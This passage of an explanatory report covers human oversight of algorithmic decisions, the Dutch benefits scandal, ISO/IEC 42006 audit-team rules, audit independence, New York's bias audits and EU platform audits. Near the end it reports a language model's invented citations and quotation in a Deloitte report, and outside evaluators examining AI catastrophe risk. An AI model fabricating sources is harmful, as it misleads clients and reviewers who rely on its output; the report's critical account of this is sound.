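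The civil servant knew only that the model had selected the file. She received no details of the information behind the score, so she had to look for the problem herself. One factor in the score was Dutch citizenship. Applicants without it received higher scores, and a reviewer who didn't know this couldn't correct for it.

Reviewers could ask parents for more evidence and label them fraudsters, however small the error. Parents who asked what was wrong or missing often received no answer. A missing signature on a childcare contract was enough for the authorities to reclaim all the benefits a family had received and stop future payments. The debts could easily reach tens of thousands of euros. If a parent labelled a fraudster owed more than €3,000, the authorities also assumed, without checking, that the parent had acted intentionally or with gross negligence, and refused to let them repay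 in instalments.

The authorities had to show that their fraud detection recovered enough money to cover its cost, and a reviewer who cleared a parent recovered nothing. Amnesty calls this requirement a perverse incentive to seize as much money as possible, whether or not the accusations were correct.

In 2016 and 2017, four government advisory bodies warned that the design of the benefits system could push people into serious financial trouble. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and by that summer 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward as victims.

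The reviewers had authority, but the powers Amnesty describes were mostly over parents. By the time a reviewer opened a file, the suspension had already harmed the family. Showing the reviewer the reasons for the score might have exposed the use of nationality, but it wouldn't have saved a family that lost everything over a missing signature, because the rules allowed that. Amnesty presents the model as a small but important part of the scandal.

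The lender can test its own referral desk by picking ten files and asking the reviewer why the system referred each one. If she can't say, she is in much the same position as the Dutch civil servants. The lender should also make sure that a referral has no effect on the applicant except delay until a person has decided.

### Whether supervision excuses flawed systems

Ben Green, an American researcher who studies governments' use of algorithms, argued in 2022 that policies requiring human oversight can do harm. He examined 41 such policies and found that people are unable to do what the policies expect of them. As a result, the policies legitimise faulty systems without fixing them. Officials feel safe adopting a system because a person will check it, and when it causes harm, the agency and the vendor can avoid responsibility. Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm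 at all and to provide evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan before the agency could go ahead.

Green's first point is too strong as a general rule. The right practice helped students in Bahner and colleagues' simulator notice faults, and airport screeners found most of the real prohibited items in covert tests. But he is right that organisations shouldn't assume oversight works, because a review team can add more errors than it removes, and nobody would notice unless the organisation tested the team.

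His second point is harder to prove, because nobody can observe whether an agency would have abandoned a system if it couldn't promise human review. The Dutch case only partly supports it. Manual review may have reassured officials, but it can't have won over the public, because the authorities kept the model secret for years.

Johann Laux, who also co-wrote the study of automation bias in the AI Act, agrees that human overseers are unreliable but thinks institutions can compensate. Democracies limit officeholders' terms and powers, require them to give reasons, and let courts and the public hold them to account, rather than relying on them to be competent and honest. Laux calls this "institutionalised distrust" and would apply it to the people who oversee AI. The lender already does some of this when a second officer checks overrides and internal audit checks the analyst.

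This is a good answer to the problem of unreliable individuals, but adding more layers doesn't guarantee better oversight. Amnesty found that outside oversight of the Dutch tax authorities failed because it was fragmented, lacked binding powers and faced a secretive organisation. An extra layer helps only if the people in it can see the evidence and act on it. Laux's principles also come from democratic theory, and nobody has measured whether organisations that follow them make fewer wrong decisions.

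Sterz and colleagues argue instead that oversight can work if supervisors have power, knowledge, self-control and suitable intentions. The Dutch reviewers didn't know why the model had selected a file, and the pressure to recover money worked against suitable intentions. The four conditions therefore help explain why supervision fails, but they are less useful for showing that it succeeds because they include no thresholds. A team could appear to meet all four and still overturn too many correct recommendations, so the lender needs its test results as well.

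Some people value human supervision for reasons other than catching errors. *Better together*, an article on the AI Act, links it to fairness in the form of accountability and empathy. An applicant may reasonably want a person to listen to her and answer for the decision, even if that person is no more accurate than the software. But supervisors can do this only if applicants can reach them, and the Dutch parents mostly got no reply.

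Neither Laux nor Sterz and colleagues fully answer Green's concern about systems that an organisation shouldn't use at all. A reviewer can't correct a harsh policy by checking individual files, and her presence may make the policy look more humane than it is. The lender should decide in advance what evidence would lead it to withdraw the system. If six months of seeded errors and checked overrides show that review doesn't reduce wrong decisions, the lender should stop presenting human review as a safeguard and change how the review works. If the system's own errors are also too many or too harmful, the lender should stop using the system until it has fixed them.

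## Assembling a competent audit team

The lender can test its reviewers and give them real authority, but applicants, investors and regulators can only rely on the lender's own account of the results. An audit firm can give them an outside opinion if its team understands lending, statistics, law and auditing. Few people are good at all four, so the firm has to decide what every auditor must know and what it can leave to specialists on the team.

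The most detailed published rules on audit team competence are in ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO (2025) issued in July 2025 for certification bodies that audit AI management systems against ISO/IEC 42001. It supplements ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. Certification bodies must follow both standards, and national accreditation bodies check that they do. India's National Accreditation Board for Certification Bodies (NABCB) uses a checklist, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*, that reproduces the clauses of both.

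A firm that audits algorithmic decision systems but issues no ISO/IEC 42001 certificates doesn't have to follow ISO/IEC 42006. It can still use the standard as a guide to staffing, because the wider field of AI assurance hasn't yet agreed on a list of skills.

### What every auditor must know

ISO/IEC 42006 divides knowledge between the individual auditor and the team roughly like this:

| Subject | Every auditor | The team together |
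|---|---|---|
| Auditing | Principles of auditing; how management systems work; how to evaluate the monitoring of an AI management system | Tracing signs of serious harm to people back to the part of the management system that failed |
| The standard | ISO/IEC 42001 and the documents that go with it | Every control in the standard's Annex A, and how organisations implement it |
| AI | Concepts and terms; the life cycle of an AI system; who is responsible for what | Algorithms, data science and machine learning; data quality; bias; risk and impact assessment |
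| The client's business | The sector's terms, processes, technologies, risks and usual practices | Good practice for trustworthy AI in that sector; software development |
| Law | | The legal obligations that apply to AI |

Detailed knowledge of machine learning is in the right-hand column, and knowledge of the client's business is mostly in the middle one. The lender's audit team can therefore include someone who couldn't train a model herself, but every auditor on the team needs to know what a credit file is. The priorities are much the same for the lender's own case reviewers.

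Tracing harm is the hardest duty on the list. Suppose a newspaper reports that the lender refuses most seasonal workers. The cause might be a missing referral rule, a drift alert that covers only the overall refusal rate, or a reviewer's report that nobody answered. Finding the cause requires someone who can query the logs and someone who understands how the lender divides responsibility, and the two have to talk to each other.

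The table's weakness is that it names subjects without saying how well anyone must know them. Each certification body sets the depth itself, just as ISO/IEC 42001 lets the lender decide what competence its staff need. A firm could decide that a half-day slide presentation is enough training in machine learning. It would do better to define the depth as a task, such as "identifies which applicants are missing from the lender's calibration chart".

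### The entry criteria

The criteria for selecting auditors are more precise. According to NABCB's checklist, each auditor needs:

- a university education, or professional training at an equivalent level;
- four or more years in a full-time IT or data protection job, and a year or more of work related to AI;
- at least 24 hours of training that included audits of AI management systems and how to manage an audit;
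- at least ten audit days, or three complete management system audits, within the last five years;
- continuing professional development that keeps her knowledge of AI and auditing current.

The audit experience must be gained under a more experienced auditor and include at least one full certification audit and one surveillance audit, the yearly check between certifications. Audits of other management systems, such as those for quality or information security, count, so an auditor can meet this criterion without having seen an AI system audited.

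The wording doesn't make clear whether the year of AI work can be one of the four years, so the firm should ask its accreditation body before it hires someone with exactly four. Years spent in lending don't count. A data protection lawyer with one year of AI cases could satisfy the work criterion without being able to program. Two such lawyers might each qualify as auditors, but they would fail as a team because neither could supply the knowledge of algorithms that the team must have collectively.

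A team leader must also have taken an active part in every stage of at least three management system audits, from planning to the final report, under an auditor who has already conducted at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Few auditors had that experience when the standard came out, so it includes a transition period. For up to two years after the year of publication, which appears to mean until the end of 2027, three audits of information security systems under ISO/IEC 27001 can replace the three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. A firm that expects to need new team leaders in 2028 should already be placing candidates on AI audits.

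All of these criteria describe a person's past. ISO/IEC 17021-1 adds the only one that concerns performance. A competent evaluator must watch a new auditor conduct an audit before the firm authorises her, and the firm must observe each auditor on site from time to time afterwards.

### Technical experts and contractors

The firm can fill gaps with technical experts, who advise the auditors but don't act as auditors. An expert works under an auditor's direction, and an auditor accompanies the expert during the audit. The entry criteria don't apply to experts. The firm chooses them case by case, so a statistician with no audit experience could join the team.

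At the lender, the expert might ask the performance analyst for the default data and explain why it doesn't cover refused applicants. The auditor then decides whether this gap breaches a requirement and writes the finding. If she doesn't understand the expert's reasoning, she will be signing a finding she can't defend when the lender objects. As a simple precaution, she can explain the finding to the expert in her own words before it goes into the report.

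An expert can add to the team's collective knowledge, but she can't replace the knowledge that every auditor must have. Even if the team includes someone with fifteen years in credit risk, the auditors still need to learn how lending works.

ISO/IEC 42006 bars a certification body from outsourcing any part of an ISO/IEC 42001 audit to another company, even one with a well-equipped testing laboratory. The body can still contract an individual auditor or expert, including one who works for another organisation, because the general standard doesn't treat that as outsourcing. A small firm can therefore contract a named specialist who works at such a laboratory.

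### How long an audit takes

ISO/IEC 42006 also determines how much time the team gets. The calculation starts with the number of people involved in the life cycle of the client's AI systems. NSAI, Ireland's national standards body, which also issues certificates, then scores factors such as a regulated sector, complex systems, high-risk uses and outside suppliers, and adjusts the base time by a percentage. Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, a guide from an audit firm, gives these base times in auditor days and attributes them to the standard:

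| People involved | Client only uses AI | Client produces AI | Client has several roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 3.5 | 5 | 6.5 |
| 11–15 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 16–25 | 4.5 | 7 | 9.5 |
| 126–175 | 9 | 13 | 17.5 |

The count includes contractors and part-time staff, converted to full-time equivalents, and people who support the AI indirectly, such as the IT department. At the lender it might come to 12: six case reviewers, the performance analyst, the compliance officer, the accountable manager and three engineers. If the lender bought its system from a vendor and only uses it, the base audit time is four days. If its own engineers built the system, the lender has several roles and the base time is eight days.

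Headcount is a strange measure of how much there is to audit. The base time is the same whether the lender receives 20,000 applications a month or 200,000. If a lender with several roles dismissed its six reviewers and let the system decide everything, the number of people involved would fall to six and the base time would fall from eight days to six and a half, even though the risk to applicants would rise. The percentage adjustments can correct this only if the person scoring the client notices the problem.

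The firm can divide the days among several auditors, but it can't reduce the total. The total has to cover report writing and team discussions, and the firm must add time to check how the client corrects each failure. Trainees' and interpreters' hours don't count towards it. The two standards seem to conflict on technical experts. ISO/IEC 17021-1 excludes their time, while ISO/IEC 42006 describes its audit times as covering the audit team and any technical experts on site. Until an accreditation body settles the point, the firm should treat the expert's days as additional to the total.

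These allowances leave little time to examine real decisions. Reading 100 of the lender's referral files at 12 minutes each would take 20 of the 32 hours in four eight-hour days, leaving 12 hours for interviews, documents, logs and the report. A firm that thinks it should read at least 100 files will have to sell the lender more time than the minimum, and may lose the job to a competitor that offers only the minimum.

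### A team for the lender

Suppose the lender built its own system and wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Its base time is eight days, and the adjustments for a regulated business and a high-risk use add 25% (an invented figure), which makes ten. The audit firm proposes three people:

| | Lead auditor | Data auditor | Credit-model expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | Degree; nine years in IT security, the last 14 months on AI projects | Degree; six years as a software engineer, three of them with machine learning | Fifteen years building credit models for banks |
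| 24 hours of training | Yes | Yes | Not required |
| Audits in the last five years | Twelve, all of information security | Two, with eight audit days in all | None |
| Role she can fill | Team leader, during the transition period | Auditor-in-training | Technical expert |

The data auditor understands models far better than the lead auditor does, but she is two audit days short of the required experience. She can still join the audit as an auditor-in-training if the firm appoints an evaluator who could take over her duties and who bears final responsibility for her findings. Here the evaluator would be the lead auditor, who would also have to supply all ten audit days herself because a trainee's time doesn't count toward them. The lender's audit then gives the data auditor the missing days, provided one of her earlier audits was a surveillance audit. At the next client of this size, the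 two auditors can do five days each.

Together, the three people cover auditing, information security, machine learning, data quality and bias. None of them knows the law on AI, so the firm must either add a lawyer as a second expert or train the lead auditor on the rules for automated decisions and human oversight. Both auditors also have to learn about lending. They could spend a day with the credit-model expert before the audit, working through a few closed loan files without the system's recommendation.

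The lead auditor can't approve her own work, so the firm needs people outside the audit team. Someone who took no part in the audit must review the report and decide on the certificate. The reviewer must meet the same entry criteria as an auditor. A table of required knowledge in the standard's final draft, also from ISO (2025), lists as many subjects for reviewers as for auditors, and fewer for those who accept the client's application and pick the team. The firm can give the decision to a generalist if somebody else reviews the report. If the lender appeals, the people who handle the appeal must also meet the entry criteria and can't have done the audit or made the decision.

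Each client therefore needs at least three fully qualified people, plus the trainee and the expert. The qualified people can swap roles from one client to the next, so a firm with four or five qualified auditors could run a steady business. A firm with only one AI specialist can't issue these certificates by itself.

### Whether one year of AI experience is enough

Someone could meet the criterion of a year's work "related to AI systems" by training credit models or by keeping a list of the company's chatbots. The lead auditor's 14 months were of the second kind. If the lender showed her a calibration chart in which predicted and actual default rates agreed, she might well accept it as proof that the model works. The credit-model expert would ask about the applicants the lender had turned down, because the chart can't show whether they would have defaulted.

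There is little evidence on how many years of experience an auditor needs. In Dissanayake and colleagues' coding experiment, programming skill seemed to matter more than experience with AI agents. The experiment did not involve auditing, but it suggests asking what a candidate did during her year of experience rather than whether she completed it.

One year may be enough for the certificate itself. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit examines the management system: whether the lender has identified its risks, chosen suitable controls, followed its own procedures and met its own objectives. The auditors don't have to test the model, but they do have to judge whether the lender tests it properly, so the team needs at least one person who has done such testing. The standard allows that person to be an expert rather than an auditor.

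NABCB's checklist requires every certificate to state that it doesn't authorise the labelling of products, processes or services, so a lender with a certificate cannot advertise its scoring model as certified. The checklist also notes that a certification audit is not an audit of legal compliance. According to ISO, the certificate can form part of a wider scheme for products, but such a scheme needs its own tests.

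Testing models is a separate service, and a year of general AI work is not enough preparation for it. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) gives the example of the British Standards Institution, which examines clients' algorithms, models and datasets and uses an international standard to measure bias consistently. An audit firm that wants to offer a similar service should give candidates a practical test. It could prepare 20,000 artificial loan applications and plant three faults: the model undervalues seasonal income, some applicants appear twice, and one input reveals whether the borrower later defaulted. The candidate would have two days to find the faults and an hour to explain them to someone who works in lending.

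The set should also contain a few things that look like faults but aren't. Suppose the lender normally refuses 20% of applicants but refused eight of the 25 from one small town. That is three more than expected, but chance alone would produce eight or more refusals about 11% of the time. A candidate who reports this as discrimination would embarrass the firm and waste the client's money. As with the lender's reviewers, the firm needs to know how many real faults a candidate finds and how many false ones she reports.

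### Where the auditors will come from

An audit firm will find few people who already meet all these requirements. The UK government counted more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market and estimated that they employ 12,500 people, but many of those people probably don't do audits, because independent third-party firms make up only a relatively small part of the market. Assurance firms told the government that they had difficulty finding staff with the full range of skills, including machine learning, law, governance and standards. Nobody could tell them exactly which combination of skills an assurance professional needs.

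Training in AI assurance is scattered. In *Where will AI assurance skills come from*, published by the British accountancy body ICAEW, one practitioner says "There's no university course for this" and describes the learning as self-driven and self-paced. Dan Howl of BCS, the British professional body for computing, gives a basic grasp of statistics and Bayesian probability as an example of the knowledge that underlies AI assurance skills.

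Suppose an auditor at a lender uses a tool that compares refusal rates for 40 groups of applicants. The tool has an 80% chance of flagging a group that the model treats unfairly, and a 5% chance of flagging one that the model treats fairly. If the model is unfair to five groups, the tool will flag about four of them and about two of the others, so most flags will be right. If the model is unfair to only one group, the tool will still flag about two groups wrongly, so most flags will be wrong even if it finds the unfairly treated group. An auditor who doesn't understand why the same tool's flags are less reliable in the second case will trust them equally in both.

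Buying better tools won't solve the shortage. According to a World Privacy Forum report cited by the UK government, as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm, so the team needs someone who can identify those tools.

The firm will probably have to train its own auditors, starting with either information security auditors or data scientists. An experienced information security auditor still needs the year of AI work, while a data scientist needs the 24 hours of training and the ten audit days, which she could in principle complete within a few months. Training the data scientist is therefore quicker on paper, but she needs supervised places on real audits, and a new firm with two clients has few to offer. Learning to interview a defensive manager also takes longer than ten days. The sensible course is to train both and send them out in pairs, as in the lender's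 team.

### Britain's plan for a profession

The UK government considered three ways of raising the quality of AI assurance: certifying or registering individuals, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting whole firms. It chose to start with individuals. Process certification is slow and expensive, and the government feared that certifying processes now would suggest a consensus that doesn't exist. It also thought the market was too young and too varied for general accreditation of firms. This choice doesn't conflict with ISO/IEC 42006, which covers only firms that certify one kind of management system.

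The plan has moved slowly. The roadmap promised a consortium to prepare the new profession in September 2025, but the consortium did not start until June 2026. BCS leads it, and its members include the UK Accreditation Service (UKAS), which accredits certification bodies, the British Standards Institution, the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI's effects on society. In its first year, the consortium is supposed to produce a framework of skills and competencies, a voluntary code of ethics with a process for registering people who follow it, and a list of the information auditors need from their clients. *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), from the technology trade association techUK, predicts that AI auditing will be the first specialism with its own certificate, because it is the most mature part of the market.

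At the end of September the consortium was still working on the code and the framework. techUK's *One year on* (2026), the programme for a meeting to review the roadmap, listed the same gaps that had prompted the plan: no agreed competency framework, unclear career paths and no professional body to uphold standards. Most recently, in *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*, which techUK published on 30 November, Buckley (2026) says the consortium's work on the profession is continuing and asks the government to support flexible routes to certification.

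The first year began in June 2026, so it ends in mid-2027, and a certificate for auditors would come later. The lender's own duties under the AI Act start in December 2027 if it operates in the EU. An audit firm that waits for the British framework before hiring will have very little time to train its recruits. A firm can instead write its own profiles now from the ISO/IEC 42006 table and compare them with the framework when it appears.

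### What the existing certificates prove

Several private organisations already certify AI auditors. Their entry requirements and exams change, so a firm should check the current ones before it pays for a course.

ISACA, a professional association known for its IT auditor qualification, offers a certificate called Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA). Candidates must already hold that qualification or a comparable one in auditing or accounting. They take a multiple-choice exam on AI governance, how organisations build and run AI systems, and audit techniques. A pass shows that a trained auditor has learned the concepts, but not that she could find faults planted in a set of loan applications.

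BABL AI, a company that audits algorithms, teaches a series of courses on machine learning, risk assessment, governance and the statistics of bias testing. The series is open to people without an audit qualification. Its content is closer to the data auditor's work at the lender, but the certificate doesn't give its holder any audit experience.

ForHumanity, a non-profit, writes detailed audit criteria for particular laws and examines people on how to apply them. Its certificate proves knowledge of those criteria, so it is most useful to a firm that audits against them.

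The lead auditor in the lender's team would gain most from a course that teaches substantial statistics. The AAIA would suit her experience, but she might still accept that calibration chart as readily as before. The data auditor needs time on audits more than any of the three certificates. None of them replaces the work and audit experience that ISO/IEC 42006 requires, although a recognised qualification in AI management systems is part of the evidence a certification body must collect on each auditor.

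The quality of the certificates is also hard to judge. In September 2025 the UK government found that none of the existing certificates in AI assurance came from a UKAS-accredited organisation. Accreditation would mean that an outsider had checked whether the issuer tests people competently and impartially. Without it, an employer has to look at the exam itself.

### The partner who used AI to pass an AI test

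A certificate or training record is only as reliable as the test behind it. In February 2026, it emerged that KPMG Australia had fined a partner A$10,000 (about €6,000) for cheating in an internal course on the use of AI. According to The Irish Times' *KPMG partner in Australia fined over using AI to pass AI test* (2026), the partner uploaded training materials to an AI platform to help answer the questions. The firm also made the partner retake the test. It had caught several other employees using AI in internal exams in the preceding months.

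International Accounting Bulletin's *KPMG Australia penalises partner* adds that the partner is a registered company auditor. The course told participants to download a reference manual, so consulting it was evidently allowed, but uploading it to an AI tool to answer an exam question broke the firm's rules. The partner took the training in July, and internal monitoring detected the upload in August. The firm's chief executive, Andrew Yates, called the use of AI in training and testing "a very hard thing to get on top of".

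Auditors were cheating on tests before they had chatbots. Ho reports in *U.S. Audit Regulator Disciplines KPMG Australia for Cheating by its Auditors* that the American regulator of company auditors fined KPMG Australia $450,000 in 2021 because its auditors had cheated on internal tests. AI now lets an auditor cheat alone and in seconds, and a firm without KPMG's monitoring might never have noticed.

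The case undermines the test. If a language model can answer the questions from the manual, a correct answer is weak evidence of the ability of the person who submitted it. The same problem affects the 24 hours of training that ISO/IEC 42006 requires, private certificates, and the lender's own course for its reviewers. Using a chatbot on a test doesn't prove that someone is bad at the job, and nothing suggests that this partner audited AI systems.

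The firm can let candidates use the tools they will have on a real audit, including AI, because auditors increasingly use AI in their work and banning it from every exam would be difficult to enforce. The firm can then question candidates in person about what they found. For example, a candidate who reports that a lender's model undervalues seasonal income should be able to say which figures convinced her, what else could explain them, and what she would ask the lender's analyst next.

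## Controlling the quality and independence of audits

A team that understands lending, statistics, law and auditing can still write a misleading report. It may be lenient with a client that also buys its training courses, or reach a conclusion without having seen the log of overrides. Mistakes also go uncorrected if nobody checks the draft. Firms and regulators try to prevent these problems with rules on who may audit whom, what auditors can see and who reviews their work.

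### Why the firm that trains a client can't certify it

ISO/IEC 42006 separates certification from advice. According to NABCB's checklist, a certification body may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on risk management or on management systems for AI, information security or data protection. It also may not carry out their internal audits, even if it calls them "inspections" or "assessments".

A certification body may teach courses that are open to the public, as long as it passes on only generic information that anyone could obtain. This permission does not cover in-house courses or courses designed for one client. The lender's compliance officer could attend a certification body's open seminar on ISO/IEC 42001, but if the same body trained the six case reviewers on the lender's own files, it could not certify the lender.

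Suppose a firm earned €60,000 by training a lender's reviewers and building their practice files, and then sent auditors for ten days at €1,500 a day. To check whether the training worked, the auditors would have to judge their colleagues' course. If they reported that the reviewers still missed half the errors, they would be criticising a service that earned their firm four times as much as the audit.

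The rule makes sense even if everyone is honest, because people who designed a course tend to look for the errors it covered. If none of the practice files had a missing warning, an auditor from the same firm might not think to test for one.

A certification body that has done a client's internal audits should normally wait at least two years before certifying that client. The same period applies to individuals. A consultant who finished designing the lender's referral rules in March 2026 should not audit it before March 2028, even if she has moved to a certification body that never advised the lender.

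This separation can raise prices and lower the quality of audits where experts are few. A country might have only four firms that understand credit models. If one trained a lender's reviewers, another does its internal audits, and a third doesn't issue certificates, the fourth can charge what it likes or send its least experienced people. The auditor would be independent but might know less than the ones the lender had to exclude.

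The standard lets auditors identify opportunities for improvement, so they may point out that the lender's drift alert ignores seasonal workers. But they can't recommend a particular alert or product, even if they know one that would work, so the lender has to pay somebody else for the solution.

Using separate providers for training and certification is probably worth the drawbacks when a lender wants a certificate, because the applicants and investors who rely on it can't inspect the work behind it. The lender can reduce those drawbacks by choosing its certification body first and buying training elsewhere. If it only wants to improve, not to convince outsiders, it can hire the best expert for everything and describe the result as advice rather than certification.

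The rule still lets the client choose and pay its certification body, which creates another conflict of interest. A lender that dislikes one firm's findings can look for a more lenient firm next time. Certification bodies must show that commercial pressure doesn't compromise their impartiality, but a client's customers have no practical way to check this.

### When a client withholds evidence

Before a certification audit, the certification body must ask the client which relevant information is too confidential or sensitive to show. This could include source code, raw data, or records of how well the client's controls work. The body then decides whether it can audit the management system adequately without this information. If it can't, it must tell the client that the audit cannot take place until the two sides have arranged access. They also have to agree on how the auditors will protect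 what they see.

A client can keep some information from its auditors. For example, if a lender's vendor refuses to show its source code, the auditors can probably still judge whether the lender monitors the model properly. But if the lender won't share its override log, they can't tell whether reviewers ever disagree with the system. The auditors could read the log on the lender's premises, with applicants' names removed but case numbers left in, so that they can match each override to its documents.

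The certification body has a conflict of interest because it judges what is essential and loses the fee if it calls off the audit. It should give this decision to the person who will review the report instead of the person who sold the job.

An access rule can't help if nobody kept the records. Verma and colleagues describe how AI developers often treat documentation as time-consuming and optional, and how poor logs hinder auditors. If the lender never logged when reviewers opened the payslips, the auditor should report that as a finding rather than accept a manager's assurance that reviewers always open them.

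### New York's bias audits

New York City has required audits of hiring software since July 2023. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires an employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion to have a bias audit less than a year old and to publish a summary of it. *Null Compliance* (2024) calls this the first law in the world to require companies to conduct and publish such audits of commercial products.

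The city's rules are fairly strict about independence. An auditor can't have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, can't work for the employer or the vendor, and can't have a significant financial interest in either. But the rules don't require the auditor to know any statistics or understand recruitment.

The audit is narrow. The auditor groups candidates by sex and by race or ethnicity, then divides each group's selection rate by that of the most successful group. A tool that picked candidates at random would score close to 1 for every group, although it would be useless for finding good employees. The audit doesn't cover age, disability, or whether recruiters can notice a wrong score. This law also doesn't stop an employer with poor ratios from using the tool, though the employer may be breaking laws against discrimination.

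Few employers have published audit reports. For *Null Compliance*, student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices the law requires for applicants. Gerchick et al. (2025) searched for every public audit up to early November 2024 and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. These came from about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use hiring software of some kind.

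The gap doesn't prove that nearly every employer is breaking the law, because outsiders can't distinguish employers that ignore the law from those it doesn't cover. PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* explains that the law's final version covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and that employers have broad discretion to decide whether theirs do. Many employers also lack data on applicants' race and gender.

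The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is responsible for telling them apart. In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published a review of the department's enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that he called it "ineffective". The department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies. The Comptroller's staff found 17 potential cases, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). If all 17 were real violations, the department had caught at most 6% of them.

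Timko and Schmidt list further problems in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*: inconsistent handling of complaints, incomplete records, few checks begun on the department's own initiative, and inadequate reviews of the audits employers submitted. Relying on complaints works especially badly here. The Comptroller noted in his statement, republished by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), that applicants often don't know an AI tool screened them and so have no reason to complain. The department has agreed to most of his 13 recommendations.

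An independence rule for auditors did little good when few employers published audits and the regulator barely examined them. A lender that voluntarily commissions an audit likewise gains little from the auditor's independence if nobody on its board reads the report closely enough to question it.

### Audits of the largest online platforms

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act applies to online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated because they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. At least once a year, each must pay an outside organisation to audit its compliance with the Act, including its duties to assess risks to society and moderate content properly.

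The auditor can't have provided the platform with other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to provide any for 12 months afterwards. It can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and its fee can't depend on the result. But it can still sell the platform unrelated services, such as tax advice, so it may stand to lose a lot of money by upsetting the platform.

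Unlike the rules in New York, Article 37 also requires expertise. Auditors need proven expertise in risk management, as well as technical competence and capabilities. More detailed rules from 2024 allow several organisations to meet this requirement jointly, but each must be independent. An accounting firm could therefore bring in a laboratory that knows how to test recommendation algorithms. A certification body couldn't do this because ISO/IEC 42006 bans outsourcing.

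The platform has to give its auditors access to all relevant data and premises and answer their questions. The auditors then give a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments, or a negative one. If the opinion is negative or comes with comments, the platform has a month to explain how it will follow the recommendations, or why it won't.

Platforms have to publish these audit reports but may remove confidential information first. The Commission and the national regulator get the complete version, with reasons for each removal. This is a sensible way to protect trade secrets, because authorities with legal powers can still check whether the removed information supports the conclusion.

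In *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024), Terzis, Veale and Gaumann warned that traditional audit firms might standardise algorithmic audits so heavily that researchers' more ambitious methods would disappear. They also expected tight deadlines and chains of subcontractors to weaken the audits. The first reports came out in late 2024, after their paper. In some, the auditors declined to reach a conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating. That is understandable from a firm worried about contradicting a regulator, but it left readers without an opinion on some of the most disputed questions.

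The EU's Digital Services Act requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against risks such as harm to public debate, but it does not specify how effective they must be, so auditors have little to measure them against. Auditing a lender is easier because the auditor can count the wrong decisions that remain after review.

### AI in auditors' own work

At least until recently, the largest audit firms did not know whether using AI made their audits better. In June 2025 Britain's Financial Reporting Council, which regulates auditors, published a review of how the six largest firms approve automated tools, including AI, for use in audits of company accounts. The firms did not formally monitor how the tools affected audit quality, and mostly tracked how often staff used them.

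Suppose an audit firm has an AI tool read all 2,000 of the lender's referral files for one month instead of having people read 100. The tool's usage figures would look excellent, but they wouldn't show whether it catches wrong recommendations. To find out, the firm could ask two experienced auditors to read 200 of the same files without the tool. About ten of the recommendations in those files are likely to be wrong. If the auditors find all ten and the tool missed four, the firm can't treat a clean result from the tool as proof that the lender's decisions are sound. The firm should also count the correct recommendations that the tool flagged as wrong, because someone has to spend time on each one.

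Relying on AI can introduce errors into an audit report, as happened at Deloitte Australia. The Australian government had hired the firm, for about A$440,000, to review a system that automatically penalises job seekers who don't meet their obligations. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that Deloitte's report cited works that did not exist, including a book supposedly by one of his colleagues. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment on Robodebt, the Australian debt-recovery scheme. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that its team had used a language model, and in October 2025 agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The government department said the corrections did not affect the findings or recommendations.

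An internal reviewer should have caught these errors without any knowledge of AI. The original report listed about 140 references. At five minutes each, a junior employee could have looked them all up in 12 hours. Comparing the quotation with the judgment would have taken a few minutes more. The reviewer also needed to know the subject. Rudge knew it well enough to become suspicious of the book as soon as he read its title.

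Checking references isn't enough, because a report can cite real documents that don't support its conclusions. The person checking the draft should also trace several important findings back to the evidence. If a draft on the lender says the analyst answers every report from reviewers within ten working days, that person should ask to see the dates of the reports and replies. If the only evidence is an interview with the analyst, the draft should say so.

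One good example of such a review is by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic had argued in a report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) re-examined the staff survey behind part of this argument and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". The sample was also small and the questions too coarse. METR agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that had since appeared, but wrote that the report itself did not adequately support it. An audit firm's reviewers should likewise be willing to send back a draft that does not adequately support its conclusion, even if they believe the conclusion is correct.

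Firms can test this willingness by planting an invented reference or an unsupported finding in an occasional draft, and removing it before the report goes to the client.

### Evaluators inside AI developers

The companies that develop the most advanced AI models have begun to let outside evaluators work inside their offices. This gives evaluators far more access than an ordinary audit and has made the tension between access and independence easier to see.

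Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced "employee-like" access for a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and desks. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in a few predefined categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

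On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. The terms differ considerably:

| Assessor | What it examines | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people with access close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff; redactions in set categories |
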